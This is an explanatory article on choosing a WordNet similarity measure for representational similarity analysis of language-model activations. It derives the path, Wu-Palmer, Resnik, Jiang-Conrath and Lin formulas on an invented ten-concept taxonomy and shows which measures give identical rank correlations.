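# Choosing a WordNet similarity measure for representational similarity analysis of language models

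## What is compared when a model's activations are correlated with WordNet?

A taxonomy sorts concepts by kind. For example, a robin is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Researchers have asked whether language models, which learn by predicting words in text, come to arrange concepts in the same way. A common test compares two sets of distances between words. The first is measured in the model, which represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and is the distance between two words' vectors. The second is measured in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, and is the distance between the words' places in its hierarchy. If words that are close in WordNet also tend to be close in the model, the researcher concludes that the model encodes the taxonomy to some degree and reports a correlation coefficient as the measure of that degree.

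### WordNet's noun hierarchy

Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began WordNet in 1985 and based its design on theories of how people store words in memory. Its basic unit is the synset, a group of words that can all express one concept. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of "board", which belongs to both {board, plank} and {board, committee}. A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets, so anyone measuring the distance between two words has to choose which synsets to use.

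An "is a kind of" link connects each noun synset to its hypernym, the more general concept directly above it. In the 1993 version, a canary is a finch, a finch is a passerine (a perching bird), a passerine is a bird, and a bird is a vertebrate. A robin is also a passerine, so it shares the chain from passerine upward. Miller divided the nouns among 25 separate hierarchies, with top concepts such as {animal, fauna} and {artifact}, because he thought that anything more general would carry little meaning. Later releases join all the nouns under one root, entity.

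The depth of a synset is the number of hypernym links between it and the root. For dog, the chain in these later releases runs through canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate, chordate, animal, organism, living thing, whole, object and physical entity to entity, which makes 13 links. But *Sample usage for wordnet*, part of the documentation for the widely used Python toolkit NLTK, lists two hypernyms for dog, canine and domestic animal, and the route through domestic animal skips most of the zoological categories. Wn, another Python library, therefore gives dog a minimum depth of 8 and a maximum of 13. Miller called this structure a tangled hierarchy and considered it rare among nouns, but it occurs in dog, one of the most obvious test words.

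The lowest common subsumer of two synsets is the most specific concept that includes both, and it can be one of the two synsets itself. For dog and cat it is carnivore. For dog and robin it is vertebrate, because mammals and birds are on separate branches below it. The chain above car runs through motor vehicle and, several links higher, artifact. It meets the chain above dog only at whole, three links below the root. In the 1993 version of WordNet, the two chains met at the top of the hierarchy.

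WordNet's links have no lengths, and they are uneven. Miller counts eleven levels for a Shetland pony, most of them technical terms that few speakers use, while the hierarchy of persons has three or four. A long path between two animals may partly reflect how finely zoologists have classified animals. The hierarchy also leaves out typicality. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is, yet both have the same relation to bird in WordNet. Miller suggested that such reaction times might reflect how people use the words rather than what the words mean. A language model learns from how people use words, so there is no strong reason to expect distances between its activations to match a hierarchy that leaves out usage.

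### One vector per word

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the input embedding. Each layer in a stack then recalculates every vector, mixing in information from other tokens in the text. The vector that a layer produces for a word is the word's activation at that layer. At the end, the model uses another table, the output embedding, to turn the last vector into a score for every possible next token. BERT large, a 2018 model that appears in many of the older studies, has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) examined recent Llama and Qwen models whose vectors have between 3,000 and 5,000 numbers.

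Comparing a model with WordNet requires a single vector for each word, but a word such as *dog* has a different vector at every layer and in every sentence. The model's embeddings avoid this problem because they do not vary with context. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, used the input and output embeddings of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, and kept only words that are single tokens. This restriction limits coverage of WordNet. Of the 50,688 tokens in the shared vocabulary, about 28,000 are whole words or beginnings of words, and the rarer species and tools that fill WordNet's lower levels will often be missing.

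Researchers who want to use a deeper layer must also decide how to handle words that the model splits into several tokens, and what context to present each word in. For each pair of concepts, Sakata and colleagues used the activation at the last token for the more specific concept and the mean over all tokens for the more general one. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), a study of brain recordings, presented each of 180 concepts in sentences, pictures and word clouds, and averaged the resulting vectors into one per concept and layer. The study repeated the analysis for every layer and every way of pooling tokens, and reported the best setting for each model, which is a reasonable way to look for a signal but makes the published number a maximum over many attempts.

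### Representational similarity analysis

WordNet has no vectors, so its contents can't be matched directly to the numbers in an activation. Neuroscientists had a similar problem when they wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models, because they couldn't tell which point in a brain scan corresponded to which unit in a model. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed a solution in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), and the method is named after the paper, usually shortened to RSA. It compares the distances between items in one space with the distances between the same items in the other, so the spaces don't have to be matched. Kriegeskorte and Kievit call this the "representational dissimilarity trick" in *Representational geometry*.

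To apply representational similarity analysis to WordNet, a researcher chooses n words, assigns each to a synset, and builds two n-by-n tables with the words in the same order. The first is the model's dissimilarity matrix, in which each cell holds the distance between the activations of two words. This is often cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The second table holds the distances between the words' synsets in WordNet. Both tables are symmetric and have zeros on the diagonal, so each has n(n−1)/2 values to compare. Three words, such as robin, dog and car, give three values, and 180 words give 16,110. The researcher writes out the values from each table as a list, with the word pairs in the same order, and correlates the two lists.

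Three coefficients are in use. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line, and reaches 1 only if one list is an increasing linear function of the other. Spearman's is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks, so it measures only how consistently the word pairs that are farther apart in one space are also farther apart in the other. Kendall's tau compares the word pairs two at a time. It equals the share of these comparisons in which the two lists give the same order minus the share in which they give opposite orders.

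Studies differ in which correlation coefficient they use. *Blackbox meets blackbox* (Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues, 2019), an early application to language models, used Pearson; the study of 180 concepts used Spearman; Papadimitriou and Prince used Kendall. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends the rank-based coefficients because a hypothesis about a representation seldom predicts more than the order of the distances. This reasoning fits WordNet well, since nobody has a theory on which the angle between two activations should grow by a fixed amount with each hypernym link. For hypotheses that give some pairs of words the same value, Nili and colleagues recommend a particular version of Kendall's tau.

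Papadimitriou and Prince correlated embeddings with very simple matrices, such as one in which two words have distance 0 if they share a part of speech and 1 if they do not. They warn against expecting high coefficients, which would mean that the embeddings encode little besides that one relation. They prefer to compare coefficients with one another, and include a baseline with random word classes. The same caution applies to WordNet, because activations must also encode spelling, grammar, frequency and topic, which all affect the distances.

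Each word takes part in n−1 pairs, so the 16,110 pairs are far from independent, and an ordinary significance test will give a p-value that is much too small. Nili and colleagues instead shuffle the item labels many times and check how often the shuffled tables correlate as strongly as the real ones.

Even a solid correlation with WordNet may reflect something simpler than a taxonomy. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares models with human similarity judgements and attributes their agreement to concreteness, the difference between words for tangible things and words for abstract ones. WordNet separates physical from abstract entities directly below its root, so a word list that mixes the two could produce a solid correlation from that division alone, even if the activations contain no finer hierarchy.

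### How a trained probe differs

RSA uses a model's activations without fitting anything to them. Much of the published evidence on language models and WordNet comes instead from trained probes. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse because both are often reported as a Spearman correlation with WordNet distances.

The best-known design comes from *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019), which applied it to grammar. The probe is a matrix B that transforms every activation. For two words with activations h₁ and h₂, the predicted distance is the squared length of B(h₁ − h₂), and training adjusts B to bring these predictions as close as possible to the known distances in a tree. The matrix can stretch the dimensions that help, shrink those that do not, and combine them freely. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint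 in Structural Probes*, trained such a probe on BERT large with WordNet distances as the target. On held-out sentences, the probe's predictions reached a Spearman correlation of 0.816 with the true distances at the best layer. When the probe could only stretch or shrink the existing dimensions, without combining them, the best correlation was 0.560. Neither correlation indicates what RSA would have given on the same activations, because even the restricted probe learns a weight for each dimension and RSA learns none.

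We should expect probes and RSA to give different results, since the taxonomy seems to occupy only part of the activation space. In one variant of their probe, Limisiewicz and Mareček could discard all but 263 of the 1,024 dimensions without loss. Sakata and colleagues trained linear maps from specific concepts to the general ones above them, and found the relevant information in some 150 to 250 dimensions out of several thousand. A probe can isolate those dimensions, but RSA includes every dimension at its natural scale, so the others may outweigh them. A high probe score is therefore compatible with a modest RSA correlation, because the hierarchy can be recovered from the activations even if it isn't the main thing that determines the distances between them.

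Because a probe is trained, it can memorise its training words instead of detecting the relation between them. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which a small neural network had to recognise hypernyms from BERT's activations. It was right more than 90 percent of the time if the more specific word had already occurred in its training data, but less than 60 percent of the time, close to chance, if both words were new. Cao and colleagues also point out that Limisiewicz and Mareček tested only pairs of words from the same sentence. This may help to explain a conflicting result in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto, 2021), which reports that linear probes failed to recover WordNet's structure and turns to a nonlinear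 one. RSA has no training phase, so it cannot memorise its word list. It measures the model's existing distances directly, though crudely.

### Where the WordNet distances come from

Any interpretation of the correlation is only as good as the WordNet matrix used to compute it. WordNet contains only links, and the researcher chooses the formula that turns them into distances. Researchers nonetheless tend to treat the resulting matrix as ground truth. Limisiewicz and Mareček, for example, call their target distances "gold" values, the usual term for correct answers.

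A distance matrix depends on a decision about how to turn structure into numbers. For one of their tests, Papadimitriou and Prince combined part of speech with tags from the dictionary site Wiktionary, using a scheme they describe as a heuristic. Two words that shared both received distance 0, two that shared only a part of speech 0.25, and two that shared only a tag 0.5. WordNet distances depend on the same kind of decision, though they look more objective because they come from a standard software package. The simplest formula, path length, counts the links on the shortest route between two synsets. The Leacock-Chodorow, Wu-Palmer, Resnik, Lin and Jiang-Conrath measures use the depth of the hierarchy or the frequency of words in a corpus.

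The choice of measure can matter a good deal for a single comparison. In WordNet, canine and feline both sit directly under carnivore, and living thing and artifact both sit directly under whole. Each pair is two links apart, so path length puts canine as far from feline as living thing is from artifact. If a model's activations set canine close to feline and living thing far from artifact, that difference doesn't raise its correlation with WordNet under path length, but it does under a measure that takes depth into account.

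## How is each WordNet measure calculated?

Researchers devised the WordNet measures for different tasks, from choosing Chinese verbs to retrieving medical articles, and each paper has its own notation, which makes it hard to see how closely the formulas are related.

An invented taxonomy of ten concepts is small enough to check every formula by hand:

- entity (0)
  - animal (2)
    - bird (4)
      - robin (6)
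    - mammal (3)
      - dog (4)
        - poodle (8)
  - artifact (1)
    - vehicle (2)
      - car (3)

The root, entity, has depth 0, so animal has depth 1, robin, dog and car have depth 3, and poodle has depth 4. The number in brackets is the concept's information content, which matters only for the measures that use a corpus. In the formulas, x and y are two synsets, s is their lowest common subsumer, and d(x) is the depth of x. For robin and dog, s is animal. For dog and poodle, it is dog, and for car and any of the animals, it is entity. To compare words rather than synsets, most of these authors use the most similar pair of senses.

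### Measures that count links

In the late 1960s Quillian modelled human memory as a network of concepts, in which the number of links between two concepts predicts how far apart they are in meaning. Rada, Mili and colleagues (1989), in *Development and application of a metric on semantic nets*, turned this idea into a measure. They defined the distance between two sets of concepts as the average length of the shortest path over all pairs drawn from the two sets. For two single concepts, this is just the path length:

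path(x, y) = d(x) + d(y) − 2d(s)

The path from x to y goes up d(x) − d(s) links to the subsumer and then down d(y) − d(s) links. For robin and dog, the total is 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 links.

Rada and his co-authors tested the measure on MeSH, a hierarchy of about 15,000 medical terms that librarians use to index articles, and it worked surprisingly well. Budanitsky and Hirst, in *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness* (2006), attribute this partly to the narrow subject, which keeps the hierarchy fairly even. WordNet covers a much broader range of subjects, and its links vary much more in how large a step in meaning they represent. Resnik, in *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, points out that a single link connects rabbit ears to television antenna, a small step in meaning, and a single link also connects phytoplankton to living thing, a very large one.

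Software often reports path length as a similarity, 1/(1 + path), which is 1 when a concept is compared with itself and approaches 0 as the path grows. NLTK gives dog and cat a similarity of 0.2 because they are four links apart through carnivore. The formula keeps the order of the pairs but shrinks the differences between long paths. The first link lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.5, while the seventh lowers it only from 0.143 to 0.125.

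Leacock and Chodorow's measure, published in 1998, compresses path length with a logarithm instead. They wanted to help a program decide which sense of a word a sentence uses. Their formula is:

LC(x, y) = −log( (path(x, y) + 1) / 2M )

M is the maximum depth of the taxonomy, which is 4 in the example. Adding 1 to the path length counts the nodes on the route instead of the links, and avoids taking the logarithm of zero when x and y are the same synset. With base-2 logarithms, robin and dog score −log₂(5/8), or 0.68. In Budanitsky and Hirst's implementation on WordNet, two words for the same synset score 5.08, a synset and its direct hypernym score 4.08, and synsets two links apart score 3.50. The first link therefore lowers the score by 1 and the second by 0.58.

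The Leacock-Chodorow measure doesn't adjust for how deep the two concepts are, because the maximum depth M in this formula is the same for every pair. Any two pairs with the same path length therefore get the same score. Yang and Yin (2022), in *Evaluation of Taxonomic and Neural Embedding Methods for Calculating Semantic Similarity*, treat the measure as simple link counting with a logarithm applied to the result.

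The Wu-Palmer measure does adjust for depth. It comes from work on machine translation, Wu and Palmer's *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection* (1994). English uses *break* for many kinds of breaking, but Mandarin has no equally general verb, and a translator has to choose one that fits the action and its result. Wu and Palmer tested a commercial system with 13 fixed translations of *break* on 157 sentences, and it got 30 right. One of the two authors translated the same sentences and needed 68 different Chinese expressions. They concluded that a program should be able to fall back on the nearest concept for which Chinese does have a verb, and for that it needs a measure of nearness:

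WP(x, y) = 2N₃ / (N₁ + N₂ + 2N₃)

N₁ and N₂ are the distances from x and y up to their lowest common subsumer, and N₃ is the distance from there to the root. If all three are numbers of links, N₁ + N₃ is the depth of x and N₂ + N₃ is the depth of y, and the formula becomes:

WP(x, y) = 2d(s) / (d(x) + d(y))

Wu-Palmer similarity is twice the number of links shared by the routes from the root to x and y, divided by the total number of links in both routes. The routes to robin and dog are three links each and share only the link from entity to animal, so the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. The route to poodle is the route to dog plus one more link, so the similarity of dog and poodle is 6/7, or 0.86.

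Yang and Yin rewrite the formula as 1 − path(x, y)/(d(x) + d(y)), which makes the effect of depth easier to see. Siblings just below the root are two links apart and their depths add up to 2, so their similarity is 0. Siblings at depth 10 are also two links apart, but their depths add up to 20, so their similarity is 0.9. The assumption is that concepts become more specific toward the bottom of the hierarchy, so siblings there differ only in details. Whether a similarity can be exactly 0 depends on how depth is counted. The formula in Wn's documentation counts the nodes between the subsumer and the root, so even a pair whose subsumer is the root has a small positive similarity.

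### Measures that use a corpus

Wu-Palmer still treats each step down the hierarchy as equally informative. In 1995 Resnik proposed replacing steps with an estimate of how specific each concept is, based on how often people mention it. For a concept c, let p(c) be the probability that a noun taken at random from a corpus names c or anything below it. The information content of c is

IC(c) = −log p(c)

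Resnik estimated p(c) from the Brown Corpus, a million words of American English. Each time the noun *dime* occurred, he added 1 to the counts for dime and every concept above it, including coin and cash. He then divided each concept's count by the total number of nouns. Every noun falls under the root, so the root has a probability of 1 and an information content of 0. A concept can never be more probable than its hypernym, so information content stays the same or rises at each step down.

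With base-2 logarithms, each additional unit of information content halves the probability. In the example, dog has an information content of 4, so one noun in 16 in the imaginary corpus refers to some kind of dog. Poodle is only one link below dog, but its information content is 8, which corresponds to one noun in 256.

Resnik's measure is the information content of the lowest common subsumer:

Resnik(x, y) = IC(s)

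Resnik reasons that two concepts are similar to the extent that they share information, and that they share whatever is true of the most specific category containing both. In WordNet, that category is coin for a nickel and a dime, but medium of exchange for a nickel and a credit card. In Resnik's example of *doctor* and *nurse*, the most specific category containing both medical senses is health professional, which has an information content of 8.844. If *nurse* means a nanny, the category is person, which has an information content of only 2.005. When the hierarchy offers more than one candidate for the lowest common subsumer, Resnik uses the one with the highest information content.

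The measure uses links only to find the subsumer, so the positions of x and y below it make no difference. In Budanitsky and Hirst's example, money and credit score the same as dime and credit card because both pairs meet at medium of exchange. In the invented taxonomy, dog has a similarity of 4 to both poodle and itself.

Jiang and Conrath, in *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy* (1997), brought the links back and used the corpus to decide how long each one should be. Their starting point is the probability that something is an instance of the more specific concept c, given that it is an instance of its hypernym h. Every dog is a mammal, so the probability of dog given mammal is p(dog)/p(mammal), and likewise for any other link. Taking minus the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference:

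−log p(c | h) = IC(c) − IC(h)

Jiang and Conrath confusingly call this quantity the strength of the link, even though a higher value means a greater distance. A link is short if the more specific concept accounts for most mentions of the general one. In the example, half of the mentions of mammals are of dogs, so the link between mammal and dog has a length of 1. Only one in 16 mentions of dogs is of a poodle, so the link between dog and poodle has a length of 4.

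The distance between two concepts is the sum of the link lengths along the route. From robin up to animal the lengths are 2 and 2, and from dog up to animal they are 1 and 1, which makes 6 in all. The values for bird and mammal appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, as intermediate values do on any route, and what remains is

JC(x, y) = IC(x) + IC(y) − 2IC(s)

For robin and dog this is 6 + 4 − 4 = 6, as before.

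Budanitsky and Hirst calculated Jiang-Conrath distances for 65 pairs of nouns, using WordNet and the Brown Corpus. In ten of the pairs, one concept is the direct hypernym of the other, so the path length is 1, but the distances range from 0.2 for *asylum* and *madhouse* to 5.9 for *glass* and *tumbler*. Judging by the corpus, the assumption that all links are equally long is far from true.

Jiang and Conrath also proposed a more elaborate version, which multiplies the length of each link by three other factors:

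weight(c, h) = [β + (1 − β)·Ē/E(h)] × [(d(h) + 1)/d(h)]^α × [IC(c) − IC(h)] × T(c, h)

Here E(h) is the number of concepts directly below h, and Ē is its average over the hierarchy. The factor in the first pair of brackets shortens links in crowded parts of WordNet, such as the plants, where one concept can have several hundred others directly below it. The depth factor lengthens links near the root, and T allows for links other than "is a kind of". Setting α to 0 and β and T to 1 removes all three adjustments. Jiang and Conrath found that the settings made little difference to their results. Budanitsky and Hirst present the simple formula as the Jiang-Conrath measure.

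In *An Information-Theoretic Definition of Similarity* (1998), Lin objected that earlier researchers had proposed and tested formulas without stating their assumptions. He instead derived a formula from stated assumptions. Let C be the amount of information that two things have in common, and T the amount needed to describe both completely. Lin assumes that similarity depends only on C and T, is 1 when the two things are identical (so C equals T), and is 0 when they have nothing in common. He also assumes that if the things can be compared in two independent respects, their overall similarity is the average of the two similarities, weighted by the amount of information in each description.

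The formula follows in one step. Divide the description into a part of size C that the two things share completely and a part of size T − C in which they share nothing. The similarity is 1 in the shared part and 0 in the other, so the weighted average is

(C/T) × 1 + ((T − C)/T) × 0 = C/T

In a taxonomy, Lin imagines picking some member of x and, independently, some member of y. Describing both takes IC(x) + IC(y). What they have in common is that each belongs to s, and stating this for both takes 2IC(s). The similarity is therefore

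Lin(x, y) = 2IC(s) / (IC(x) + IC(y))

which gives 4/10, or 0.4, for robin and dog. Nearly all the work in this derivation is done by the weighted average, and Lin acknowledges that it is his strongest assumption. Anyone who finds it arbitrary has no more reason to prefer Lin's formula than any other that rises with C and falls with T.

Lin's formula resembles Wu-Palmer, and the two sometimes agree closely. In Lin's example, the closest shared ancestor of *hill* and *coast* is *geological formation*. The probabilities in his corpus are 0.00176 for *geological formation* and about 0.00002 for each of the other two, which gives a similarity of 0.59. Both concepts are two links below *geological formation*, which is three links below *entity*, so Wu-Palmer gives 6/10, or 0.6. For *brother* and *monk*, however, Lin reports 0.16 under his own measure and 0.50 under Wu-Palmer. Both are kinds of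 *person*, which is some way down the hierarchy, and that depth raises their Wu-Palmer score. Lin's score is lower because so many common nouns refer to people that knowing two things are both persons conveys little information.

### Two weights and three forms

Five of the six measures fit into a single scheme. Give every link in the taxonomy a weight, and let D(x) be the sum of the weights on the links from the root down to x. Two choices of weight and three ways of combining the sums then produce the following table:

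| Weight of a link | D(x) + D(y) − 2D(s) | D(s) | 2D(s) / (D(x) + D(y)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Path length | Depth of the subsumer | Wu-Palmer |
| IC of the lower concept minus IC of the upper | Jiang-Conrath | Resnik | Lin |

If each link has a weight of 1, D(x) is the depth of x. If each link's weight is the gain in information content along it, the intermediate values cancel and D(x) is the information content of x, because the root's information content is 0. The table leaves out Leacock-Chodorow, which is just a logarithm of path length. Resnik's measure becomes the depth of the subsumer when every link has a weight of 1, though that depth is not one of the six named measures.

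Each concept can be pictured as the set of links above it. Dog has the links into animal, mammal and dog, while robin has the links into animal, bird and robin. With unit weights, the left-hand column adds up the links that belong to only one of the two concepts, giving 4, and the middle column adds up the links they share, giving 1. The right-hand column is the shared links as a proportion of the total, with each shared link counted twice because it belongs to both sets, giving 2/6.

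Blanchard, Harzallah and Kuntz worked out much of this scheme in *A generic framework for comparing semantic similarities on a subsumption hierarchy* (2008). They note that Wu-Palmer and Lin are both versions of Dice's coefficient, which measures the overlap between two sets. They also separate the information that two concepts share, which is Resnik's measure, from the information that distinguishes them, which is Jiang and Conrath's distance. Lin's measure is then 2R/(2R + J), where R is the Resnik similarity and J is the Jiang-Conrath distance. For robin and dog, R is 2 and J is 6, which gives 4/10 again. Wu-Palmer can be calculated in the same way from the depth of the subsumer and the path length.

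The two rows are equivalent if the probability of the lower concept given the upper one is the same for every link. Lin observed that his measure then coincides with Wu-Palmer. Every link also has the same gain in information content, so Jiang-Conrath and Resnik become path length and subsumer depth multiplied by a constant. WordNet doesn't come close to meeting this condition. Some concepts have one or two hyponyms and others have several hundred, and a concept with hundreds of siblings can hardly account for as large a share of its hypernym's mentions as a concept with one sibling or none.

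Other link weights would give further measures. For example, Blanchard and colleagues consider splitting a concept's probability equally among the concepts directly below it, so that the weight of each link is the logarithm of their number. This needs no corpus, and it makes links longer in crowded parts of the hierarchy, whereas the density factor in Jiang and Conrath's elaborate version makes them shorter there. Longer links make sense because being one of several hundred kinds of plant is very specific, but shorter links also make sense because such a long list suggests that the kinds differ only slightly.

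The scheme is exact only for a tree, in which each concept has one hypernym. Dog has two in WordNet, so D(dog) has two possible values with unit weights. Multiple hypernyms also mean that the shortest route between two synsets may not pass through their deepest common subsumer. The lower row is less affected because the gains in information content from the root to dog add up to IC(dog) by either route, so only the choice of subsumer is ambiguous.

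### The ten pairs compared

The next table gives all the measures for every pair among animal, robin, dog, poodle and car. Path length and Jiang-Conrath are distances, so a low value means the concepts are close. The other measures are similarities, so a high value does. To build a dissimilarity matrix from the similarities, a researcher can subtract Wu-Palmer and Lin from 1, and Resnik and Leacock-Chodorow from their highest values.

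| Pair | Subsumer | Path length | Leacock-Chodorow | Subsumer depth | Wu-Palmer | Jiang-Conrath | Resnik | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, poodle | dog | 1 | 2.00 | 3 | 0.86 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| animal, dog | animal | 2 | 1.42 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| animal, robin | animal | 2 | 1.42 | 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| animal, poodle | animal | 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.40 | 6 | 2 | 0.40 |
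| robin, dog | animal | 4 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.33 | 6 | 2 | 0.40 |
| animal, car | entity | 4 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| robin, poodle | animal | 5 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.29 | 10 | 2 | 0.29 |
| dog, car | entity | 6 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| robin, car | entity | 6 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| poodle, car | entity | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The measures disagree about whether robin is closer to dog than animal is to car. Both pairs are four links apart, so they tie on path length. Wu-Palmer similarity is higher for robin and dog (0.33) than for animal and car (0), because robin and dog share the link into animal, while animal and car share no links. Jiang-Conrath distance is smaller for animal and car (5) than for robin and dog (6). The links between animal and car are short because animals, artifacts, vehicles and cars appear often in the corpus, while the links down to bird and robin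 are longer.

The two obvious improvements on path length, accounting for depth and accounting for word frequency, move these two pairs in opposite directions. Using a corpus doesn't determine the direction by itself. Lin and Jiang-Conrath use the same three numbers for each pair, but Lin agrees with Wu-Palmer here and Jiang-Conrath does not.

Jiang-Conrath also yields some unexpected distances. With the invented numbers used here, robin is farther from poodle (10) than from car (9), although robins and poodles are both animals. The distance includes all the information content of both concepts below their subsumer, so a concept that is rare in the corpus is far from nearly everything. The same thing happens in WordNet. In Budanitsky and Hirst's list, *oracle* and *sage*, which are both persons, are 26.2 apart, while *grin* and *implement*, whose only shared subsumer is the root, are 16.6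 apart.

Resnik gives the ten pairs only three different values, because they meet at only three different concepts. Wu-Palmer and Lin separate the pairs that meet below the root, but give 0 to all four that meet at the root, however long the path. Pairs that meet only at the root are also common in practice, at least in the version of WordNet that Budanitsky and Hirst used, which has 11 top concepts under an artificial root. Twelve of their 65 pairs meet only there, and all twelve have a similarity of 0 under both Resnik and Lin, while their Jiang-Conrath distances range from 16.3 to 29.7.

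## Which measures must give the same correlation, and which can differ?

A rank correlation uses only the order of the word pairs, from closest to farthest. If two WordNet measures put the pairs in the same order, with the same ties, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are identical for both, whatever the activations are. *Order-based Equivalence Degrees for Similarity and Distance Measures* treats such measures as redundant for information retrieval. Pearson's correlation also depends on the spacing of the values, so it can change even when the order does not. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) list this as one of its shortcomings in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*.

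### Measures that always produce the same order

Let L be the path length between two synsets. The similarity 1/(1 + L) and the Leacock-Chodorow score, −log((L + 1)/2M), both fall whenever L rises, as long as the maximum depth M is the same for every pair. Both therefore rank the pairs in the reverse order of L, with the same ties. So path length and the two similarities must give the same Spearman correlation with the activations and the same Kendall's tau, apart from a minus sign if the researcher doesn't convert the similarities into distances. Finding the same Spearman correlation for path length and Leacock-Chodorow is not evidence that a result is robust to the choice of measure.

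This still holds for words with several senses if the researcher uses the most similar pair of senses, because the pair with the shortest path also has the highest Leacock-Chodorow score. It can fail if the researcher averages over sense pairs. Suppose word pair A has two sense pairs, with paths of 1 and 7 links, and word pair B has two with paths of 3 and 4 links. The average path is 4 links for A and 3.5 for B, so B is more similar by path length. But with M = 4, the average Leacock-Chodorow score is 1.11 for A and 0.84 for B, so A is more similar by that measure.

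A second exception arises if M varies within the list. This can happen when the list mixes nouns and verbs, because WordNet has separate hierarchies for them. If M were 16 for nouns and 12 for verbs, two nouns 4 links apart would score 2.68, while two verbs only 3 links apart would score 2.58.

As long as M is the same throughout, its value doesn't matter, even for Pearson's correlation. Changing M adds the same constant to every score, and changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every score by a constant, but neither changes Pearson's correlation. The Python package rsatoolbox also offers the cosine similarity between two dissimilarity matrices. As its *Comparing RDMs* page explains, this measure doesn't subtract the mean first, so an added constant changes the result.

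Wu-Palmer and Lin also have equivalents, because both are versions of Dice's coefficient. Blanchard and colleagues prove that replacing Dice's coefficient with Jaccard's, which divides what two concepts share by everything that belongs to either of them, never changes the order of the pairs. If D is the Dice similarity, the Jaccard similarity is D/(2 − D), which rises whenever D does. Applying Jaccard's coefficient to depths gives a measure by Stojanovic that orders pairs exactly as Wu-Palmer does. Applying it to information content gives a measure by Pirró and Euzenat that orders pairs exactly as Lin does. *A framework for unifying ontology-based semantic similarity measures* (Harispe, Sánchez and colleagues, 2014) presents the Pirró and Euzenat measure alongside many others.

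However, Blanchard and colleagues show that even a small change to a formula, such as using a different mean in Lin's measure, can change the order of the pairs. Lin's measure divides the shared information by the arithmetic mean of the two concepts' information content. Suppose two pairs each share 1 unit of information, and the concepts have information contents of 1 and 3 in the first pair and 2 and 2 in the second. Lin's measure gives both pairs 0.5, but using the geometric mean gives the first pair 0.58 and the second 0.5.

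### Word lists with constant depth or information content

Path length and Wu-Palmer can order pairs differently, but not if every word in the list is at the same depth, k. The depths of any two words then add up to 2k, and the formulas become:

path(x, y) = 2k − 2d(s)

WP(x, y) = 2d(s) / 2k = d(s) / k

Only d(s), the depth of the lowest common subsumer, still varies. A deeper subsumer means a shorter path and a higher Wu-Palmer similarity, so path length, subsumer depth and Wu-Palmer all rank pairs in the same order of similarity. Each is also a linear function of the others, so Pearson's correlation is the same for all three, apart from sign. In the example taxonomy, robin, dog and car are all at depth 3, and all three measures put robin and dog closest and tie the other two pairs.

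The choice among these measures therefore matters only to the extent that depth varies within the list. In Yang and Yin's version of the formula, Wu-Palmer similarity is 1 − path/(sum of depths). It ranks the pair with the longer path as closer only if that pair's sum of depths is larger by a greater factor than its path is. For example, animal and car are 4 links apart and their depths add up to 4, while robin and poodle are 5 links apart and their depths add up to 7. The path between robin and poodle is 1.25 times as long, but their sum of depths is 1.75 times as large, so Wu-Palmer makes them the closer pair.

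If all the depths in a list are between 7 and 9, the summed depths of any two pairs can differ by a factor of at most 9/7, or 1.29. Wu-Palmer then can't reverse the order of a pair 4 links apart and a pair 6 links apart, but it can reverse the order of pairs 8 and 10 links apart. The depths of everyday words can easily vary more than this, since WordNet has many more levels for animals than for kinds of people.

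Path similarity and Wu-Palmer similarity can rank two pairs in opposite orders only if the pairs have different subsumers. If the subsumer is the same, d(s) is fixed, so a larger sum of depths always means a longer path and a lower Wu-Palmer similarity. The exception is pairs that meet at the root, which all have the same Wu-Palmer similarity.

The corpus-based measures behave in the same way if every word has the same information content, k. Jiang-Conrath distance becomes 2k − 2IC(s), Lin similarity becomes IC(s)/k, and Resnik similarity remains IC(s). The three measures are again linear functions of one another, so all three coefficients agree. Matching the words for frequency only partly meets this condition, because the information content of *dog* also depends on how often the corpus mentions poodles.

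Path length and Jiang-Conrath could give different results even for a list that met both conditions. Path length depends on the subsumer's depth and Jiang-Conrath on its information content, and a deep concept on one branch may be more common than a shallow concept on another. This can't happen along a single chain from the root, because information content never decreases with depth there. The subsumers of the ten example pairs are entity, animal and dog, which form such a chain, so Resnik and subsumer depth rank the pairs in the same order.

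All of this assumes that the taxonomy is a tree. In WordNet, concepts such as dog have more than one depth, so a list can have constant depth under one convention but not another, and a pair's deepest common subsumer need not be the one with the highest information content.

### The correlations in the example

Suppose the distance between a model's activations for any two of the words animal, robin, dog, poodle and car equaled their path length, the number of links between them in the example taxonomy. If path length is the right description of the taxonomy, no model could encode it better. The table gives the correlation a researcher would report for the ten pairs under each measure, after converting every similarity into a distance.

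| Measure | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | 1 | 1 |
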